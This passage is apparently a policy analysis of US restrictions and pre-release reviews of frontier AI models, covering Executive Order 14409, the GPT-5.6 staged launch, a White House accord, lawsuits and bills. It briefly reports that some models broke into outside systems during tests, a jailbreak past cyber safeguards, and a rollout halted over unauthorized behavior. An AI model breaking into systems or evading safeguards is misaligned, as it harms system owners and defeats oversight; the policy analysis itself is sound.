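2. For each promise, an action that somebody can check and a date for it.
3. A verifier other than the developer or the official who signed the order.
4. An end date, with renewal only for written reasons.
5. Notice of an alleged breach, time to correct it, and a penalty in proportion to it.
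6. The agencies that accept the settlement, and any disputes it leaves open.
7. A public version, in which the parties leave out attack methods but keep the standards and deadlines.

The European AI Act already provides for part of this, because the Commission can make a developer's commitments binding in a formal decision. American officials could do much of it by exchanging signed letters with the developer.

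The promise to report malicious activity could be made more precise, as in this example with invented numbers. Anthropic would have to notify a named agency within 72 hours of confirming that somebody had used Mythos 5 to enter a computer system without permission, including during Anthropic's own tests. CAISI would inspect a sample of the company's incident records every three months. If Anthropic missed a report, it would have 14 days to explain and correct the failure. A second missed report within a year would lead to monthly inspections. The duty would end after 18 months unless the agency gave reasons to renew it.

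Such a term takes longer to negotiate, and 18 days is already a long time to be offline. But the parties could have restored Fable 5 under a one-page agreement about the repair and allowed 60 days to write the rest. Officials would resist this order, perhaps because Anthropic would be negotiating the long-term terms with its products back on sale.

A settlement also needs to address customers, who lost a product in June without warning and had no part in the talks. Spencer Fane advises them to demand contract terms that require notice of any pending restriction, since the letters give them no right to it. The government could help by requiring the developer to publish the date and scope of each change in access.

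### Lifting a restriction in stages

The government restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations four days before it cleared Fable 5. The best reason for this was that defenders got a valuable tool back while engineers were still working on the public version. Officials could also identify the users, so a mistake would have been easier to contain and reverse.

Lifting a restriction in stages can also produce evidence, but this stage produced little. It lasted only four days, and the organizations in Annex A were among the least likely to attack anyone. They were also using Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that officials were worried about, so their good behavior couldn't show whether Fable 5's classifiers would prevent misuse by other users.

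A different stage could have tested those classifiers. Anthropic could have returned Fable 5 to the public with almost every cybersecurity request diverted to Opus 4.8, then diverted fewer requests as testers failed to get past the new classifier. Most customers would have had the model back sooner, and officials would have learned something about how well the classifier worked.

Lifting a restriction customer by customer also creates problems that lifting it for everyone on one date avoids. Organizations on the approved list gain an advantage over competitors that aren't, and small companies and foreign allies tend to get access last. The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.6 in much the same way, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers. Partial access can also weaken the pressure to lift the rest of the restriction, because once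 the best-connected companies have access, officials hear fewer complaints about those still waiting.

These drawbacks are tolerable for a few days but much harder to defend after several months. If officials lift a restriction in stages, they should publish how they choose the first users and what result will start the next stage. They should also set a date when the restriction ends unless they give reasons to keep it.

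## Coordinating later releases with the government

In June 2026 Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases, but neither side published what that would involve. President Trump had already ordered a process for such work. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. Officials finished the design in August but kept it private, so outsiders know the process mainly from the order's text and from what happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

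### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department only had to be consulted, although it runs CAISI and imposed the June 12 restriction.

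Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered and may have to ask. The order lets officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered.

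The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

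The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public gets it later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this sequence correctly, but news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a program for sharing models with the government before the public gets them, which is true but leaves out the partners' earlier access. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model to themselves, so a developer that reads "30 days" as the whole delay could miss its launch date by weeks.

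The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government a model for five days and still comply with the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, says an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which it calls longer than an entire product cycle. The final order doesn't provide for a government verdict or require a developer to wait for one. If testers find something alarming on the last day, the order leaves the developer and the government to decide what to do.

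Under a clause in the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the export controls of June 12 a stark contradiction of this clause. The controls contradict its spirit more than its wording, because the clause limits only what that one section authorizes. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the power to impose export controls. A developer that declines the review can therefore still face a restriction under a different law.

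The Congressional Research Service points out that the review could miss a risk if a major developer does not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short to find a problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

The government also has its own reasons to want early access. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the NSA may want to use a model that it is supposed to be assessing. If an intelligence agency had a model like Mythos 5 for 30 days before defenders did, it could find flaws in foreign systems and have a reason not to disclose them. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review, but leaves their content to the framework.

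### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed. OpenAI briefed officials on its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, according to a company statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model on June 26 as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Altman wrote that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned an open-access launch for the same day.

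The request went beyond the process in the order, which covers government access to a model before partners get it and the choice of those partners. Officials asked OpenAI to add a partner stage to a launch that didn't have one, and to delay the public release until that stage ended. OpenAI may have preferred this to a dispute like Anthropic's, but the order didn't entitle officials to the added stage or the delay.

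Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials received a list and did nothing with it. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise describes the partners as entities vetted by the federal government. Altman's remark is secondhand, but he had less reason to be diplomatic with employees than in a launch announcement. If he was right, officials could keep a particular company from using GPT-5.6 without issuing a decision that the company could challenge.

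On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but both it and the administration acted as if it needed permission. The Center for American Progress argues that this formalized government approval of public releases, but "formalized" is too strong without a legal requirement.

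The 13-day delay was modest, and shorter than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline. OpenAI's customers also didn't lose a product they were already using. For a developer, however, not knowing when the delay would end was a bigger problem than its length. On June 26, Altman could tell customers only that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

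In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun dictating which companies and other organizations could get the newest frontier models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen early users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program, Daybreak. A White House official responded that the White House doesn't provide approvals for AI releases from private companies.

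The report and the denial could both be accurate, because choosing who gets a model early is different from approving its public release. But if officials choose the early partners and can also ask the developer to limit access to those partners until officials are satisfied, they effectively decide when the public gets the model, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5.6.

If the government chose the partners alone, it would also go further than the order, which describes a joint selection with the developer. The order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. Suppose a developer wants to include a Canadian power company whose software runs on both sides of the border, and officials want only American firms. The developer could insist and risk a longer review, but most developers would probably drop the company, leaving it to defend itself with weaker tools.

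The order states the purpose of early access, so outsiders can judge a list of partners against that purpose. The partners should "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A list of mostly large technology companies would therefore fit the order badly, unless those companies maintain software that the hospitals and banks depend on.

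In the same week as the CNBC report, the White House launched an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the order had assigned to the Treasury. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so that organizations don't all scan the same program and leave others unchecked. This gives the government a practical reason to help choose partners, since it may know which systems nobody is checking. That reason would support asking a developer to add a water utility to its list much more than asking it to remove a bank.

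### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified. An official told Axios that something being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

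The next day, officials presented the framework to companies at staff-level meetings. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those that reviewed it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that Nvidia also took part and that the discussion covered open-source models. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), so even companies that attended were relying partly on memory, which makes it hard to comply reliably.

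Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the August 4 meeting. Most likely, the three had seen a draft but not the final version. Semafor also reports that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it would change less for developers with existing testing agreements than for newcomers, who would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about this.

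Some of the people the framework was written for told Axios in September that they still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how to define a covered frontier model. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The NSA may well have a precise threshold that it can't show to people without security clearances, but a developer who can't see it has much the same trouble scheduling a launch as if there were none.

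The final version also contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. That omission looked serious by September, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests. The framework is supposed to help officials examine models before release.

It is also unclear which companies formally joined the framework. In June, five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft) had agreed to voluntary government review, and Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*. Those agreements came before the framework, so neither they nor attendance at the August meeting establishes who joined. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage and readership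 among the things outsiders didn't know.

### Models released after the framework

Several frontier models came out soon after officials finished the framework. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the same month, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed. GPT-6 Astra is the most obvious candidate for review because it was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. It probably meets the NSA's threshold too, but OpenAI and the NSA use separate tests, and a company can set its threshold higher or lower than the government's.

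The launch dates don't show what part the framework played. A developer may release a model to a few customers first to follow the government's process, or to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. A model released to everyone on the first day may already have gone through a 30-day review in private. The same uncertainty applies to later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

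For each covered model, officials and the developer could publish the date of the designation, the first and last days of government access, the number and type of trusted partners, and any request to delay the release. This information would not help an attacker, but it would let customers see how long the process usually takes and let other developers check whether officials treat them alike.

### Delays that companies choose themselves

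Developers also delayed models for their own reasons in the autumn. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on September 28 to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. By contrast, OpenAI had been ready to launch GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to wait.

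On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and better align its models with human values. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

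Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This delays internal use, whereas most government reviews concern access by outsiders. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before outsiders can.

Anthropic could start training in December if it changed its mind. OpenAI could have lawfully launched GPT-5.6 in June, but it waited until officials were satisfied. A company's own delay is hard to distinguish from one the government requested when the company delays a model because it expects a request, or because an order like the one in June would cost it more than a few weeks of lost sales. Companies also have some reason to describe any delay as their own choice, since customers and investors are likely to prefer a cautious developer to one that has lost control of its schedule.

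A developer that chooses to delay a release can also shorten a later government review. If Anthropic finds and fixes a weakness in December, the NSA can't discover it three days before a launch.

### Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute

According to reports, US officials asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then reversed this in October. The order doesn't mention foreign governments. It requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access to a model, but these seem meant to protect the developer's secrets, not to stop the developer from showing its own model to others.

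The 30-day provision could explain the request. If UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it would get access after the US government under the order. Officials might also worry that every additional tester makes a leak more likely, or that Britain, a close ally with its own intelligence services, would learn about exploitable flaws before American defenders had patched them.

Without early access for UK AISI, readers of a system card would have lost one of the few independent accounts of how a model performed before its launch. The institute's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had reached the public, but CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connects that change to a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

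Developers would also have lost useful testing. A second team of attackers often finds what the first one missed, and it can test while the first is still writing its report. If officials wanted to see a model first, they could have asked for a few days' head start, which would have done far less harm than excluding the institute.

The reported reversal doesn't settle whether the framework allows foreign testers to receive models. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and on October 13 Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments. A developer planning a British test would be wise to get a written answer before sending the model.

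### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

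Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
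4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the people doing all of this.

None of these layers involves the government testing a model or choosing its first users. The accord is therefore not a published version of the August framework, although both are voluntary and concern the same companies. It mainly covers how a company supervises itself, including during training, which the 30-day review largely leaves out. The government could still ask a company that follows every part of the accord to delay a launch, and a company could agree to all the government's requests while having poor internal controls.

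The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The first version had little that an outsider could check, but officials and the companies made it more specific on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they would put their controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

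These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the promises Anthropic published in June, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor. The audit may still be lenient, because the company hires the auditor, which has a reason to go easy if it wants the contract renewed. The auditor would be more credible if it reported serious failures to the government as well as to the board.

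### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group is meant to coordinate the federal government's work and keep the United States ahead in AI (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

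Coordination was a problem in June, when Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies in turn. Bessent's department leads the work on the framework and the clearinghouse. A group that includes him and the head of the intelligence agencies could in principle give a developer one answer instead of several. It could also become one more office for developers to satisfy, because agencies keep their existing power to object even when they coordinate or consult with each other.

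On November 5, the Justice Department started the Super Intelligence Task Force, which has a very similar name to Clayton's group but is separate from it. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it deals with foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters that try to compromise American AI. The two groups work together, but the new task force's announced job does not include reviewing releases.

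### A release timetable

A developer can use the order and the GPT-5.6 case to plan a launch. The timings in this example are invented, except for the 30-day maximum, but the two-week partner preview is close to the 13 days for GPT-5.6.

| Stage | Example | What the order provides | How delay can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal testing | Before day 0 | Nothing, though the developer may already ask whether the model is covered | The developer holds the model back to improve its security or safeguards |
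| Designation | Days 0–10 | The NSA decides, with no deadline | The classified tests take longer than expected, or officials ask for more information |
| Government access | Days 10–40 | Up to 30 days | Testers find a weakness, or ask for more time |
| Partner selection | Days 30–40 | The developer and the government choose together | They disagree over a name |
| Partner preview | Days 40–54 | No set length | Officials ask to extend it, or a partner finds a fault |
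| Public launch | Day 54 | No approval required | Officials ask the developer to wait, or the developer changes its mind |
| After launch | From day 54 | Nothing | An agency imposes a binding order under another law |

The launch comes 54 days after the model is ready, although the order fixes only one period, of 30 days. The developer could save ten days by asking for the designation while the model is still under development, which the order allows. But it might lose that saving if the model's abilities changed late in training and the NSA had to repeat its tests.

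Now suppose that government testers find a way past the cyber safeguards on day 35. The developer takes 18 days to repair them, and the testers need another week to check the repair. The partners get the model on day 60 instead of day 40, and the public gets it on day 74. By day 60 the government has had access for 50 days, 20 more than the order's maximum. The developer could refuse the extra time and go ahead on day 40, but it would then be giving a model with a known weakness to partners whom officials helped choose. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within three days of its launch for a similar reason.

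The developer should therefore treat day 54 as the earliest likely date and leave several weeks between it and any event that depends on the launch. It should agree on the partner list while the government is still testing, and ask officials to put any request for a delay in writing, with a reason and an end date. If they won't give an end date, the developer can propose one and say what it will fix by then. It should also prepare customers for a staged launch by keeping the previous model available until the new one has been on sale for a few weeks, because an agency can still restrict the new model after release.

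## Reviewing a restriction in court and in Congress

Anthropic didn't challenge the June 12 order in court, but one of its customers did. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, before any judge ruled on it. Export law gives challengers few grounds to sue. Several bills in Congress would replace such orders with a written procedure.

### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It sued the United States in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order applied to them directly.

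Legion asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it. According to Mayer Brown, Legion claimed, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, which is the weakest point in the department's legal case. It also argued that all frontier models can find vulnerabilities, and cited an independent reviewer who thought the government had overreacted. The reviewer was probably Katie Moussouris, since TechRadar's headline uses her phrase.

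A plaintiff in federal court must show that the defendant caused its injury and that a ruling would help. This was harder for Legion than it would have been for Anthropic, because the letter went to Anthropic, and Anthropic switched the model off. Legion argues in its complaint that Anthropic "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". This is convincing for the Canadian programmers, whom the letter barred from using Fable 5 without a license. The government could object that it never barred Legion's American staff, who lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. But according to a US official, Lutnick told Amodei on the night of the order that the goal was a complete shutdown, which makes the objection harder to defend.

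Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30. No ruling, dismissal or settlement in Legion's case appears to have been reported since.

### Who else could sue, and why Anthropic didn't

Anthropic would have been the strongest plaintiff, because the letter named it and threatened it with penalties. Anthropic's foreign employees and resellers such as AWS could also have claimed a direct injury. Members of Congress generally can't sue just because they think an order is unlawful, so they have to investigate or legislate.

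Anthropic could also have argued that it had no fair chance to respond, because in June it reportedly got a phone call with no details. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

To win on this ground, Anthropic would have had to show that the government took away something it was legally entitled to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on the legality of licensing AI models, advises regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. Anthropic had a stronger claim than a developer waiting for its first approval, because Fable 5 was already on sale and customers had contracts for it.

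However, Anthropic was negotiating with the officials it would have had to sue, needed them to accept its fix, and was preparing to go public. It did sue over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, but by then the Pentagon had canceled its contracts. A developer is more likely to sue when it has little goodwill left to lose, so courts may never review some of the government's weakest orders.

### Limits on judicial review

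People usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from that law, including its provisions on court review. Legion therefore couldn't use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a judge whether the evidence about the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic could have applied for a license and appealed a refusal, but the appeal would have gone to the head of BIS.

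A challenger can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency plainly exceeded the power Congress gave it. Courts rarely accept the second claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to lift export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company probably couldn't show that Commerce had clearly violated the statute.

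That standard weakens the argument about hosted access, because the government's reading of "export" is at least plausible. The statute requires the department to identify a technology before imposing an interim control on it. The department may have skipped that step, which would be a stronger argument for a clear violation. Even that wouldn't invalidate the whole order, because Lutnick also relied on the separate rule about military intelligence.

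Judges also defer to the executive on national security, but more when it assesses a risk than when it interprets a statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts have had to decide for themselves what most statutes mean. They are much less willing to second-guess a prediction that a foreign intelligence service might misuse a product, and the D.C. Circuit was similarly deferential when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A challenger therefore probably has a better chance disputing the meaning of "export" than the size of the risk.

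The end of the order created another obstacle, because a federal court can't rule on a dispute that is over. But if the government ends a restriction voluntarily, it must show that it is unlikely to reimpose the restriction. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government removed him from it, because the government hadn't ruled out putting him back. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restore the license requirement, which would help Legion make the same argument. The government would reply that any new order would concern a new risk, and perhaps a new model.

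Courts also make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for a full case but are likely to recur. Eighteen days is short enough, but Legion would have to show that a similar order was likely to affect it again. A claim for lost revenue would have left the court something to decide, but the government is immune from such claims unless Congress has allowed them.

### The First Amendment argument

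Export law's exemption from ordinary review doesn't prevent a claim under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The best-known precedent is also an export-control case. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish it, and he sued in 1995. During the case, the government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department.

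In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that source code is speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing rules in the Export Administration Regulations gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. Lutnick used the same regulations against Anthropic 27 years later.

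The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though judges can still find its reasoning persuasive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that encryption source code is protected speech, and that ruling still stands.

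To apply these cases to Fable 5, a challenger must first identify the speech that the order restricted. The weights are the least promising candidate. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The *Bernstein* court protected source code because people read it, but hardly anyone reads a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks, and Anthropic doesn't show its weights to users.

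A speech claim based on the model's answers is more promising. Mark and Scher think the law probably protects text that people create with a model, but doesn't give the model itself speech rights. The claim would therefore belong mainly to a user, such as a lawyer at one of Legion's customers who drafts a brief with Fable 5. Courts haven't settled this. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

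A user could also claim a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. An American who lost access to Fable 5 could make a similar argument, although the letter didn't formally restrict Americans at home. A foreigner outside the United States has no First Amendment rights to assert.

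Next, the challenger would argue that requiring a license is a prior restraint, meaning the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A "classic" prior restraint, such as classifying a scientist's research, is presumed unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An "administrative" one requires people to go through an approval process. Mark and Scher put limits on API access in the administrative category and expect courts to allow them.

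That conclusion helps a well-designed licensing law more than it helps the June letter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it required prompt court review. Commerce's rules allow up to 90 days for a license decision and set no deadline if the case goes to the president. The statute also excludes ordinary court review. The *Bernstein* panel objected to much the same features.

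The court must also decide how closely to examine the order. If the government restricted Fable 5 because of the content of its answers, the order would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means. If the government was concerned only with what the model does, the order would face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important reason and doesn't allow restricting substantially more speech than necessary. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny in a case about a program for copying DVDs, because the law concerned the program's function. The Supreme Court also applied intermediate scrutiny in January 2025, when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok and gave considerable weight to the government's security predictions.

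The government's best reply is that it restricted a tool. A state can regulate lockpicks without banning books about locks, and the department could argue that it was regulating a machine for breaking into computers. It did not favor any viewpoint, and users could still ask Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model almost anything.

This reply probably works for an order against exploit development. It works less well for an order that also stopped people from debugging code and drafting briefs. It also conflicts with the best statutory argument for the June letter, that a dangerous answer is controlled "technology" because it contains useful information. Its order looks more like a restriction on speech when the department stresses that information.

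A court that took the First Amendment claim seriously would probably object most to the lack of procedural safeguards, as the *Bernstein* panel did. The government could still restrict dangerous models under a law that included them.

### The bills compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft they had released eight days before the June order, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu (D-California) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also on July 23. Anthropic has also written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes this early draft.

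| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage | A near-term risk of about the same size as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |
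| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, through the head of CISA | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | None | Not in Baker Botts' summary |
| Disclosure | Congress gets every order within three days; the public gets final orders, with redactions | A report to Congress, and notice to users where practicable | Not in Baker Botts' summary |
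| Appeal | A hearing in the department, then a court once there is a final order | Reconsideration in the department; review by the D.C. Circuit | The government must persuade a judge first |
| State law | Overrides state duties on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No general override | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

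Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional emergency order after a preliminary determination. The secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have to describe the risk, any repair that would remove it, and the criteria for ending the restriction. Once the developer met those criteria, the secretary would have to lift the order. The secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it.

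Anthropic would have benefited from most of this in June, though its comparison tests might have helped less than it would expect. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get, but only if they can get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A test showing that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws wouldn't meet that exception. Anthropic would do better to argue that the Amazon finding fell far short of a $1 billion risk, but officials would reply that they feared the next jailbreak.

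A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a full written finding that sets out the facts. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and get a decision within another 30. At the hearing, the secretary would have to share the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. But he could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final decision himself.

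Under the bill, courts could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional until the secretary issued a final order. If the secretary lifted a provisional order after 18 days, no court could ever decide whether he had followed the statute. A customer such as Legion would have even less recourse, because only the developer can ask for the hearing. This delay could be a First Amendment problem, because *Freedman* requires prompt court review.

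The publication rule has a similar gap, because the secretary would have to publish final orders and any decision to lift an order, but not provisional orders. In a case like Fable 5's, the public would get an official explanation of why the restriction ended without having seen the order that imposed it.

The act would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model in any other way on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is supposed to prevent improvised orders, but it applies only when officials give that reason. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future secretary could describe a threat as espionage, or as less than catastrophic, and send another export-control letter. A broader clause would cover any order that takes a frontier model off the market because of its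 capabilities.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's section on state law is aimed at the frontier-safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. They couldn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't clearly say whether a state could order a model offline after release.

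Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require developers to report more incidents, and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The reported changes don't include the emergency powers.

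### The other proposals

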